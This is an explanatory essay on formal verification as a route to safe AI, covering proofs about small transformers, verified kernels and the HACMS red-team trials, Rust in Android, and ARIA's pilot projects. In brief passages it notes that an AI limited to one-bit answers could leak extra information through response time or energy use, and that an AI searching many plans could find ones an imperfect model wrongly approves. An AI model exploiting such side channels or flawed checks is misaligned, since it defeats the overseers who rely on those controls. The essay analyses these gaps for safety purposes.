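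More careful methods track how the numbers depend on one another, but the computation they need also grows quickly. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using tiny transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Their networks had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers. Running such a network on every possible input proves exactly how accurate it is, but the computation required grows exponentially with the length of the input. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require an understanding of how the network worked. A more faithful understanding also gave tighter bounds. But some errors had no structure that a proof could exploit, and the allowances for these errors compounded.

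In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, later that year, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the same approach to small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every case and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. This is modest progress for networks with a single hidden layer.

Some advocates agree with critics that large networks are the wrong target for verification. Zac Hatfield-Dodds took part in the workshop where researchers drafted the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, but doesn't believe its core claims. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he called model weights "completely intractable to reason about". *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* largely agrees, but says the guarantees were never meant to be about the weights. In a comment on that post, Omohundro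 also doubted that bounding transformers would be practical, and proposed having a gatekeeper check the AI's solutions instead.

For the pump, a large model might write fifty lines of control code, and only those lines would need a proof. This sacrifices little when the job is to run a controller anyway. But an assistant that negotiates contracts doesn't produce a short program that could be proved safe. Critics think requiring such a program for every potentially dangerous use would make an AI hopelessly uncompetitive. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work would be left if people used such AI only where they could verify its answers.

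### Joining local proofs

A large system usually has too many states to verify as a whole, so engineers verify its components and then reason about the connections. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component has a contract that states what the component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. *Categorical Semantics of Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2020) gives the example of a contract that assumes a certain input is never 0. Such a contract suits a component that divides by that input, but it doesn't specify what happens if the input is 0.

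Suppose a timer in a water plant sets a pump's running time by dividing 100 litres by the measured flow, which it assumes is not 0. The flow meter guarantees a reading between 1 and 10 litres per minute as long as its power supply is steady, which satisfies the timer's assumption. Together, the two components assume only a steady power supply and guarantee a running time between 10 and 100 minutes. If the meter guaranteed only a reading between 0 and 10, both components' proofs would still be correct, but they would no longer prove anything about the running time.

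Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, turn this kind of argument into a general algebra, with funding from ARIA. In their approach, the wiring between components needs a proof of its own. For the meter and the timer, this proof has to show three things:

- The plant's assumption (steady power) implies the meter's assumption.
- The plant's assumption and the meter's guarantee together imply the timer's assumption.
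- The two components' guarantees together imply the plant's guarantee.

Engineers who have proved this can swap the meter for any other that meets the same contract, without proving anything new about the plant. The same rules apply to systems that change in steps, change continuously, or involve chance.

Guarantees are harder to combine when two components form a loop, because each component's assumption depends on the other's guarantee. In the simplest systems that Capucci and Myers consider, a component's output depends only on its current state, and its input affects only its next state. Each component can then rely on the other having met its contract so far, and the proof moves forward one step at a time. If each relied on what the other was doing at the same instant, the argument would be circular.

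Stable components can also form an unstable system when they are connected in a loop. For example, two machines might each settle down after a disturbance when run alone, but pass disturbances to each other when connected. A jolt dies out if each machine passes on half of what it receives, but keeps growing if each passes on twice what it receives.

Engineers often prove that a system is stable with a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from rest and keeps falling unless something disturbs it. One example is the energy of a pendulum slowing down through friction. Capucci and Myers show how to combine these functions by tracking what they call slack. Connecting components can use up some of the margin by which the function falls. These losses add up, and the combined function proves the whole system stable only if some margin is left. The paper is abstract. They leave practical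 tools for future work and plan to extend the method to more general requirements, such as that something must eventually happen.

Bounds on probabilities can become useless as a system grows. If a system needs all 100 of its components to work, and each has at most a 1% chance of failing, the bounds add up to 100%, so they don't limit the system's chance of failing. If each component has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the system's chance is at most one in ten thousand.

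Backups have the opposite effect. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the failure probabilities of redundant components multiply if the failures are independent. Two components that each have a 1% chance of failing would then fail together once in ten thousand times. An attacker may remove this advantage by exploiting the same flaw in both, and without independence the bound on both failing goes back to 1%.

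Limiting an AI to one-bit answers also provides less protection as the number of answers grows, since a thousand answers can carry a thousand bits. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* noted that an AI could send additional information through its response time or energy use.

Whether local proofs pay off incrementally depends on how the components protect people. If a hundred separate pumping stations each need a verified controller, verifying fifty provides about half the benefit. But if a plant's guarantee depends on a chain of contracts between its components, the guarantee doesn't hold until every contract is proved. The finished proofs may still have removed bugs and made the plant safer, but nobody can say by how much.

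For many AI components, it isn't clear what the contract should be. Nobody has a complete mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so a car's vision system has no obvious specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying the safety of the whole car instead, and mention methods for automatically inferring contracts between its parts. Other links in the chain may depend on hardware or older software that nobody has verified.

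### Proofs about models and claims about the world

All these proofs are about models of the world. Dickson's main objection is that they can only ever be about "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of it. He argues that predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level, with far more data about the body's initial state than anyone can collect.

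Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* relies on the cautious kind of world model that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, called a sound overapproximation. Such a model allows everything the real system might do, along with some things it would never do. It can start from a range of possible states, so it doesn't need exact starting data.

Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simulated robots. They let each robot's position and velocity differ from the measured values by up to 0.1, then calculated a region containing every place it might reach. This took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop. The regions grew over time because the plan didn't correct for errors along the way. With a long enough plan, the regions could overlap and fail the check even if the robots would never collide.

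That calculation was sound for simulated robots. Applying it to real robots also requires showing that the model allows everything they can do. Capucci and Myers have a rule for transferring a proof from a simple model to a more detailed one, provided that the simple model faithfully simplifies the detailed one. But only measurements can show that the detailed model fits a real machine.

One of Ammann's examples shows how large this gap can be. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber on the bat. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but, as Ammann acknowledges, it had no certified bound on its error. A simple model can be good enough for a task, but proving it sound is harder.

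Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, it must be possible to predict the world well enough to make such plans work, so good world models must be possible. This seems right, but people might not be able to understand or audit those models. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that models that include human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability.

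A capable AI also makes small errors in a model more serious. Suppose the model wrongly approves one dangerous plan in ten thousand. An AI that searches a million dangerous plans would probably find about a hundred that pass. The model therefore has to be sound for whichever plan the AI picks, not just accurate on average.

Ammann would add a runtime monitor, which compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a more cautious policy if the two disagree. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. This criticism is too strong, because a guarantee that depends on assumptions is a good reason to monitor those assumptions. But a monitor helps only if the disagreement appears before the harm does. An overheating substation transformer may give enough warning, but the release of a virus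 may not.

Hatfield-Dodds also calls the claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible "risible". The robots are a small counterexample, but his case is much stronger in biology. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he compares what such proofs would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann's narrower test of whether a virus could enter a human cell would need far less than a model of the whole body, but would still need reliable predictions of how the virus's proteins behave.

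Under Omohundro's proposal for DNA synthesis, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the synthesiser would come with a proof that it can't make anything else. This avoids almost all of the biology, because the proof requires a model of the machine and of the ways someone might tamper with it, but not of the human body. The guarantee would be only as good as the board's list, and a researcher with a harmless new sequence would have to wait for approval.

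## Verified components in critical software

People designed computers and their programs, so software is much easier to model than a virus or a human body. Engineers also have more experience with partial guarantees in software than in any other field. They often verify one small part of a system and rely on it to protect the rest.

### How a small proof can protect a large system

In 2011, Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that they could take over a car using a song on a CD. The recording played normally on a PC, but on the car's CD player it overflowed the memory set aside for it, which let the attackers run their own code. A modern car has between 30 and 100 small computers, and in this car they could all communicate. From the CD player, the attackers could replace the software on any of the others, including those that controlled the brakes. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury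 and Richards, 2017) describes this attack and several like it.

Engineers could have isolated the player. The usual tool is a microkernel, the core of an operating system and the only part that needs full access to the machine. It controls which memory each program can use and which programs can communicate. If the music software and the connection to the car's other computers had run in separate compartments, the song could have disrupted only the music, provided the microkernel had no flaws.

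A team at the Australian research group Data61 proved this kind of property for a microkernel called seL4. Their main proof shows that its roughly 10,000 lines of C do exactly what the specification requires. Further proofs show that engineers can configure the kernel so that programs in separate compartments can't interfere with each other. The team also proved that the compiled machine code behaves as the C code does, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted.

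Engineers could also have guarded the connection with a verified program that passed on only a few permitted messages. Such a guard can be tiny. RockSalt, which checks that programs from the web will stay inside a restricted area of memory, has 100 lines of code and about 10,000 lines of proof, and it runs faster than Google's checker. A gatekeeper for AI would work on the same principle. But a guard is useless if attackers can bypass it, and Kohno and Savage found three other ways into the car without touching the car itself: through a repair shop's computer, the Bluetooth connection and the built-in phone.

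The makers of the CD player could instead have ruled out the original error. The compilers for newer programming languages such as Rust reject almost any program that could read or write the wrong part of memory. This guarantee, called memory safety, is weak, since a memory-safe CD player might still carry out a stranger's command. But the check is automatic and works on as much code as people can write. According to Fisher and colleagues, the strongest proofs in 2017 required doctoral-level expertise and were feasible only for programs of up to about 100,000 lines.

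Memory safety can pay off gradually, but a proof of a microkernel's isolation guarantees no isolation until it is finished. If the proof covers nine tenths of the kernel's functions, an attacker may be able to escape through the remaining tenth. Once finished, it protects every system that people build on the kernel. For seL4, designing and writing the kernel took two person-years, proving it correct took eleven, and improving the proof tools took nine. That makes 22 in total, though Ammann gives about 27. Developers can introduce memory safety one program at a time, and each new memory-safe program leaves attackers with fewer flaws to find.

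### The HACMS vehicles

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, combined isolation, guarding and memory safety in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program. Engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, and a red team of professional hackers attacked the results. The account by Fisher and colleagues, which comes partly from DARPA itself, gives the most detail about two aircraft: a small quadcopter with open-source software and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots.

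HACMS assumed that attackers would know everything about a vehicle's design and source code but would have no physical access to it. It concentrated on remote attacks because someone could use them against many vehicles at once. It also assumed that the hardware was correct.

Before the engineers changed anything, the red team spent six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. It found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. The team connected to the quadcopter in mid-flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

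The engineers delivered a more secure quadcopter after 16 months. They had rewritten much of its software in Ivory, a language designed for writing memory-safe code, and the new system had about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved three things about it:

- The quadcopter's software is memory-safe.
- It drops any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
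- The motor controller eventually acts on every well-formed, authenticated message that reaches the quadcopter.

These proofs did not show that the quadcopter would fly well, or that messages would reach it if someone jammed the radio. The new version had also lost a little functionality, since only about 80% of its satellite navigation between waypoints was in place. The red team had another six weeks and all the source code again, and could not break in over the air. But the original quadcopter had no security, so ordinary authentication without proofs might also have stopped the takeover.

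The next phase was harder because the engineers included unverified software, as real vehicles contain a lot of software that nobody is going to verify. They gave the quadcopter a second computer for communications and flight plans, and ran seL4 on it with two compartments. One held the security-critical code, including everything that communicated with the ground. The other held Linux, an ordinary operating system, and an unverified vision program with access to the camera and Wi-Fi hardware. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter in a similar way. The red team again tried to break in remotely, but it also got full administrator control of Linux, so it could start from inside and run any code there.

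After six weeks, the red team had not broken in from outside. It had also failed to escape from the Linux compartment or disrupt either aircraft's operation from there. In one test, it attacked from on board while the quadcopter was in the air. The attack destroyed the vision program, but everything the quadcopter needed for flight kept working. When the helicopter flew with the new software, 18 months ahead of schedule, its safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

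In the last phase, the engineers added a geofence, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. They proved that the helicopter's geofence met its specification, and relied on seL4 to protect it from tampering. In the final demonstration, the helicopter stayed inside its set area both when a maintenance worker loaded malicious software and when a camera came with malicious software already on it.

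The Linux test is strong evidence that a verified component can protect a mostly unverified system. The result doesn't depend on how good attackers are at breaking into Linux, because the red team started with full control of it. But isolation did not protect the vision program. If the quadcopter had needed its camera to find a landing site, an attacker could have sent false information through a channel the kernel was supposed to allow. Six weeks of attacks also covers only a sample of what attackers might do, and an AI could try far more.

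After 16 months, HACMS had a quadcopter that resisted attack, a result that would fit into a two-year development window. However, seL4 already existed when HACMS began, and Fisher and colleagues say it was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund the program. The earlier work therefore produced both a component that HACMS could use and evidence that the program might succeed. Wider use came slowly even after HACMS. By 2017, DARPA had studied how ground robots, military trucks, ships and satellites might use the methods, and some of these studies had produced a proof of concept.

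### Where verified software has failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs across IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that had already been proved correct. In a distributed system of this kind, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to keep them consistent even when computers crash or messages get lost.

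| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make IronFleet's tools accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a duplicated request to take effect twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

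Most of the bugs came from false assumptions at the boundary with unverified code. Verdi's server treated each network read as a whole request, so it failed when a read returned only part of one. Another bug let a client hide an extra command inside the name of a data item, which caused the server to answer later requests incorrectly. Chapar's servers applied an update again whenever the network delivered it twice, so an old value could overwrite a newer one.

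Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate. They found none, although mature unverified systems have many such errors. The faulty boundary code was typically a few hundred lines long, and the researchers built a testing tool that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The proofs had therefore left much less to test. However, the sample was small, and the study did not look for bugs in the operating systems, the core proof checkers or the hardware. The faults in IronFleet's tools are especially worrying because they could make engineers believe they had a proof when they did not.

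CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces does what the original program specifies. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers.

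CompCert also had bugs, six of which silently produced incorrect code. All six were in the front end, which reads the C program and which the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from the trusted base. One PowerPC instruction has 16 bits for a number, but CompCert's mathematical model of the chip set no limit on that number. CompCert could therefore produce an instruction with a number that didn't fit, and the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it.

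After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no incorrect translations in CompCert's verified middle section, which optimises the program. They found 49 bugs in the corresponding section of GCC and 75 in that of LLVM. Partly in response to the tests, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Unlike a proved microkernel with one unproved function, the compiler became more reliable in proportion to how much of it he had verified, at least against random errors.

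The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi, which Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven announced in 2017, exploited a gap in a specification. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green asked how the vulnerability had gone unnoticed when researchers had formally proved the relevant procedure secure.

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a secret key. The attack then works as follows:

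1. The router sends the third message. The phone installs the key and starts encrypting data, using the key together with a counter that goes up with each packet.
2. The attacker blocks the phone's reply, so the router sends the third message again.
3. The phone installs the same key a second time, which resets the counter.
4. The phone encrypts new packets with counter values it has already used. By comparing packets with the same key and counter value, the attacker can work out some of their contents.

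The proof showed that an attacker couldn't learn the key, and this remained true. But it did not require the phone to install the key only once. The encryption was secure only if counter values never repeated, and nobody had proved that the key exchange would ensure this. In contract terms, the encryption assumed something that the key exchange did not guarantee. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* describes the result as a total loss of the privacy that the protocol attempts to provide. Researchers later built a more detailed model that allowed counter values to repeat. With it, they reproduced the attacks and proved that certain countermeasures stop them.

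A proof about a design can also miss bugs in its implementation. In a 2026 post, Antithesis, a software-testing company, discussed bugs in programs based on Raft, a protocol for keeping servers in agreement. Raft has a formal specification, but it leaves out much of what a real system needs, and the people and AI systems that write the programs make their own assumptions. Antithesis still estimated that starting without a formal specification would lead to many orders of magnitude more bugs. Verdi also uses Raft, but its proof covers the code that implements the protocol, which may be why Fonseca and colleagues found no errors in that code.

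These results are more encouraging about accidents than about attacks. Verifying most of a system leaves fewer places for random faults to occur, but an attacker can ignore the verified code and concentrate on the few hundred lines next to it.

### Memory safety in Android

Android, Google's phone operating system, is a large test of a weaker guarantee, memory safety. Its developers began prioritising memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. They left most of the existing C and C++ in place, and Google (2022) said converting it was not the goal. By Android 13, released in 2022, Rust made up about 21% of new code written in C, C++ or Rust.

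Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the smaller share doesn't just reflect an increase in other flaws. Google's own estimate for 2024, extrapolated from the first nine months, was 36.

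By these figures, there were roughly 70 vulnerabilities of other kinds in 2019 and 114 in 2024. Memory safety did not prevent those, but the total number of vulnerabilities still fell by about half. Google also says that memory-safety flaws tend to be more severe than others and that attackers are more likely to exploit them.

Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google attributes the rapid fall to flaws being concentrated in new code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. If flaws last λ years on average and disappear at a constant rate, code that is t years old has e^(−t/λ) times as many flaws per line as new code. With an average of 2.5 years, the value in Google's simulation, new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. Data from a study of open-source software suggest a slower decline, with a ratio of 3.4.

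If a company made all its new code memory-safe immediately, and existing flaws lasted 2.5 years on average, 55% of those flaws would be gone after two years, 86% after five and 99% after twelve. On the first odds in the earlier worked example, the expected payoff is 81% of the value of removing every such flaw. On the shorter odds it is 69%, which is 15% lower and a smaller drop than for any of the four programs in that example.

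No large company can switch so quickly, and Google's simulation allowed ten years for the change. Android's count still fell by about 84% in five years. Google said the results were better than its simulation had predicted, perhaps because its engineers had also been making the unsafe code safer. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the new languages alone.

Comparing languages gives more direct evidence. Vander Stoep estimates that Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory-safety flaw, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million. One flaw is too few for a precise rate, and people have had less time to find flaws in the newer Rust code, but neither is likely to explain a difference this large.

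The flaw was in an image-decoding library called CrabbyAVIF. Google caught it before release, and a separate protection in Android's memory system would have prevented attackers from exploiting it. Rust lets programmers mark sections of code as "unsafe" when they need operations the compiler can't fully check, and these sections make up about 4% of Android's Rust code.

The guarantee also seems to have saved work. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by largely overlapping groups of developers. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and developers reversed medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. A company can therefore have a reason to adopt memory safety even if it doesn't greatly value the security benefit. The kind of proof behind seL4 had no such advantage in 2017, when it took several times as long as writing the program.

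Google has also put safer code into systems it is not ready to replace. Ars Technica's *Google shoehorned Rust into Pixel 10 modem to make legacy code safer* (2026) reports that its Project Zero security team showed how to run code on Pixel phone modems over the internet. In response, Google added a Rust component to the Pixel 10's modem and left the rest of the old software in place.

### Faster discovery and slower fixes

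Android's improvement depended partly on people finding old flaws before attackers could use them. AI has made it much easier for both defenders and attackers to find flaws. Ammann gives examples from early 2026 that used models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox web browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated high-severity. Claude Mythos Preview found flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. It also found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine by connecting to it.

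The OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old. At the rate of decline in Google's simulation, only about one flaw in 50,000 would last that long. One example from another system doesn't refute the estimate, but studies of how long flaws last can include only flaws that someone eventually found. Old code may contain many more that people would never have found without AI. If so, leaving old code in place is riskier than it appears from Android's record up to 2025.

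Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. Android's updates for November 2026 alone fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). The most serious let an attacker run code remotely without the user doing anything. Google's earlier figures imply about 150 vulnerabilities in all of 2024, although the two counts may not cover the same software.

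Google warned in 2024 that users remain exposed to known flaws until they are patched, and that attackers were exploiting these flaws increasingly quickly. Updates are especially difficult for power stations and other infrastructure, which often run old software and are hard to take offline. Verified software avoids this delay for the flaws its proofs rule out, but only on systems that run it.

The harm this could prevent depends on how attackers get in. Ammann cites an estimate that purely technical attacks account for 30 to 40% of the several trillion pounds that cyberattacks cost worldwide each year. The rest comes from attacks that deceive people, for instance with phishing emails, or tamper with suppliers. On this basis, Ammann values a robust solution to technical attacks at a trillion pounds a year or more.

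This figure is very rough. The percentage comes from Google Cloud and Verizon reports on breaches, and applying it to costs assumes that technical attacks are about as expensive as other attacks. The percentage also seems to include attacks on badly configured systems, which Ammann elsewhere doesn't count as purely technical. Some attackers who could no longer find a flaw would presumably send more phishing emails.

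AI companies need protection against both kinds of attack. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports the priorities for AI security identified by more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Formal verification of security properties, including mechanisms to stop an AI from sending out data without permission, came ninth in importance, behind sharing information about incidents (second) and secure hardware for protecting AI models while they run (fourth). Such hardware could also benefit from verified components, so the ranking may understate their importance.

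In *Provably Safe AI* (November 2025), Tegmark said that his group was trying to verify Signal, an encrypted messaging app used by ordinary people. He expected it to become the first formally verified messaging app. Verification could prevent attacks that exploit errors in the app, but it would not stop someone who controlled the phone from reading messages on the screen.

The encryption in a messaging app also depends on mathematical assumptions that nobody has proved. Fisher and colleagues list a verified implementation of HMAC, a method of attaching a short code to a message so that the recipient can detect tampering. The program has 407 lines and the proof has 14,400. But the code resists forgery only if SHA-256, a function that scrambles data, has no pattern an attacker could exploit. If researchers or AI systems find a weakness in such a function, the program no longer protects the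 message, even if every step of the proof is correct.

Engineers can then replace the function and keep any proofs that don't depend on it, such as a proof that the app is memory-safe. The work would still have some value. But if the weakness is in the encryption itself, a replacement can't protect messages that an attacker has already recorded.

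## AI systems with guarantees in a single domain

Verified software can keep an attacker out of a water pump's controller, but the pump will still flood the street if the controller gives bad commands. To rule that out, engineers need a model of the pipes and tanks as well as the software. In a narrow-domain deployment, engineers or a gatekeeper verify an automated system's actions against a model of one setting, such as a water network, a railway or a supply chain. This doesn't require a model of the whole world, so an operator could be using such a system years before anyone finishes the full research program.

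### Suitable settings

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for non-chaotic domains that scientists understand well. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small measurement errors grow quickly. A sound model therefore has to allow for a wider range of outcomes with each extra day it predicts, and the range soon includes almost every outcome.

Human behaviour is manageable when many people's choices average out. Suppose a million households each have a 10% chance of boiling a kettle in the next few minutes. If they decide independently, the number that do will almost certainly be within 1% of 100,000. A grid operator can plan for that without predicting what any one household will do. The calculation fails when people act together, for instance at half-time in a televised football match, so the model has to include such events.

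In open conversation, a chatbot's answer may be harmless to one reader and dangerous to another, and these effects don't average out across readers. Nobody has a reliable model of either reader.

In *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*, HASH, a startup that has studied medicine supply for ARIA, considers the method ideal for systems that propose specific actions, because a verifier can work out what each action would lead to. The effect of a forecast or warning, however, depends on what people do in response.

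### A metro line and a collision-avoidance system

Engineers have used proofs in transport for decades. Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in 1998 with driverless trains, and its engineers wrote the safety software using the B method. They started with a short mathematical model of only the essential requirements, such as that two trains must never occupy the same stretch of track. They then added detail in stages, proving each time that the new model still did what the previous one required. The last model was detailed enough for a translation tool to turn it into about 86,000 lines of code. The engineers proved nearly 28,000 statements in total, and later tests found no errors in the proved software.

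The proofs hold only if the sensors locate the trains correctly and the brakes work at least as well as specified. Under those conditions, the line has paid off economically, because it runs without drivers, and in safety, because the proofs rule out one cause of collisions. But the software contains no machine learning, and the line does little to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

Neural networks are harder to verify. The ACAS Xu system gives an unmanned aircraft turning advice when another aircraft comes too close. An early version used a lookup table of about two gigabytes, too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University proved several properties of these networks. One was that, within certain ranges of distance and speed, nearly all of them would never output "clear of conflict"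 when the other aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

Each network had 300 hidden units. A unit passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so the network reduces to a linear formula for any given combination of zero and positive units. There are 2^300 such combinations, too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, ruled out large groups of combinations together and split a unit into its two cases only when it had to.

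These proofs covered single pieces of advice, but avoiding a collision depends on a series of them and on how the aircraft moves in between. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined complete encounters. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed all advice immediately and an intruder that flew in a straight line, yet they still found encounters in which following the networks' advice led to a collision. The earlier proofs remained correct, but they had not covered the most important property, which was whether following the advice throughout an encounter would prevent a collision.

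The networks were a research prototype, so nobody was in danger. They became a standard test for tools that verify neural networks, so this work was more useful to later research than as protection.

### What ARIA's pilots delivered

ARIA invited proposals for pilots in energy, transport, telecommunications, healthcare and other domains, with £5.4m for a first phase. It hoped the pilots would show that modern AI could have quantitative guarantees in real industries and encourage others to repeat the approach elsewhere.

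The energy pilot, SAGEflex, concerns the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that Britain expects to connect to its grid over the next decade. These devices could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants by shifting when they use electricity, but a central computer can't practically direct so many of them. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, software agents learn by trial and error to coordinate the devices. According to the University of Oxford (2025), grid operators have not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees.

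PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two key outputs, both from 2026. One is a method for coordinating large numbers of devices that accounts for uncertainty and the network's limits. The other is a demonstration that AI data centres could help stabilise the grid's frequency by adjusting how much power their chips use. Both could be useful to a grid operator. However, a method can account for the network's limits without proving that the system will never exceed them, and PSAL Oxford does not describe either output as a proved guarantee.

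Less is public about two other pilots. Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs clinical trials, announced a project with Nobuko Yoshida's group at Oxford to develop safe AI for designing trials. Yoshida and Dave Parker also plan to check automated business processes with PRISM, according to the University of Oxford. PRISM is a tool that calculates how likely a model is to reach a given state. It could calculate, for example, how likely a company is to pay the same invoice twice. Neither project appears to have published a guarantee for a system in use.

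The medicine-supply pilot has the most detailed public record. During 2025, HASH held more than a hundred interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 companies. HASH and researchers at Oxford and elsewhere turned the processes described in the interviews into mathematical models. HASH also generated realistic artificial data so that developers could test prototypes without a company's confidential records.

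The programme also produced Petrinaut, an open-source library for building Petri nets, which are models where tokens move between places when certain conditions are met. ARIA SgAI Notebook's *SDCPNs* (2026) describes the extended version that the programme uses. In this version, tokens carry data that can change continuously while they are in one place. For example, a token representing a batch of vaccine could carry the batch's temperature and remaining shelf life as it moves from a factory to a lorry to a hospital. Each move also takes a random amount of time, so the model can represent delays and breakdowns.

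Suppose the model allows a delivery only if the batch has an unbroken record of temperatures between 2 and 8°C or an assessor's approval. A proof like the one for the laser cutter can then show that no sequence of moves delivers a batch that has neither. Other requirements need different kinds of guarantee. The ARIA SgAI Notebook gives several rules for a delayed vaccine shipment that is getting too warm, including the three below.

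| Rule | Guarantee it would need | What the guarantee would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Never deliver a batch that has failed or still needs a quality assessment | A yes-or-no proof | Accurate thermometers and quality records |
| Never choose an intervention that makes a temperature breach more likely | A comparison of probabilities | Good models of weather, delays and how containers warm up |
| Never divert stock from a higher-priority destination to a lower-priority one | A yes-or-no proof | A correct, up-to-date list of priorities |

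The rule about interventions is the hardest to verify, and it may also be a bad rule. It would forbid a slightly riskier route even if that were the only way to reach a hospital about to run out of vaccine.

HASH expects companies to adopt the method in stages. They would first combine their data and write down how they make decisions. They would then add monitoring, predictions and recommendations for people to approve, and automate suitable decisions only at the end. HASH says each stage is valuable on its own, so the payoff would be incremental. But most of the early value would come from better data and forecasts, which a company could get without any proofs.

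Guarantees might start to help once the AI makes recommendations. HASH found that when people can't see why an AI recommends something, they often repeat the analysis by hand, so the AI adds work instead of saving it. A proof that a recommendation meets the safety rules could make some of that checking unnecessary.

The main obstacles were in building the world model, and faster proof search would not help with them. Some data existed only on individual machines, some suppliers couldn't or wouldn't share theirs, and experts had often never written down how they made important decisions. In ARIA's June interview *HASH* (2026), HASH's chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, said that a process that looks like 10 steps might really have 50 steps and 20 branches.

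HASH planned to run pilots with multinational companies in 2026, but in the June interview Vilkinsons still described real-world applications as the goal for the next year. By then, ARIA had already dropped its plan for a second phase of pilots, although the programme, which Ammann now directs, is letting the existing pilots finish. The pilots' public results so far are models, tools and research, and they do not appear to include a proved guarantee on a system that moves medicine or balances a grid.

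### Economic value and catastrophic risk

A narrow deployment can be very profitable without making a catastrophe less likely. ARIA (2025) estimated that full deployment in a critical domain such as energy or healthcare would be worth billions of pounds. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, from May 2026, puts the benefits in areas such as grid balancing and clinical trial design at hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Both estimates could be right if the benefits last for many years.

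These figures describe the value of using AI, and only the value from uses that would not have happened without guarantees should be attributed to them. HASH cites an estimate that temperature breaches cost the pharmaceutical industry more than $35 billion a year, but better sensors and ordinary forecasting might prevent much of that loss. The economic case for guarantees is stronger for electricity grids, if the lack of guarantees is what stops operators from using AI.

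AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* argues that AI could notice an overloaded grid within milliseconds, but that operators need mathematical guarantees before they can rely on it. Such a guarantee would protect people from mistakes by the operator's own AI, but it would not stop an attack by someone else's AI unless the model behind the guarantee also covered attacks. Omohundro has similarly argued that an engineer's model of a steel beam may be accurate in normal use, but that someone who tampers with the beam's manufacture can make the model's assumptions false.

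Guarantees might increase the danger from attackers. If operators let AI control a grid because of a guarantee, the AI's sensors, data and communication links become new targets. A proof that covered only accidents could therefore bring large economic benefits while making it easier to cause a blackout deliberately.

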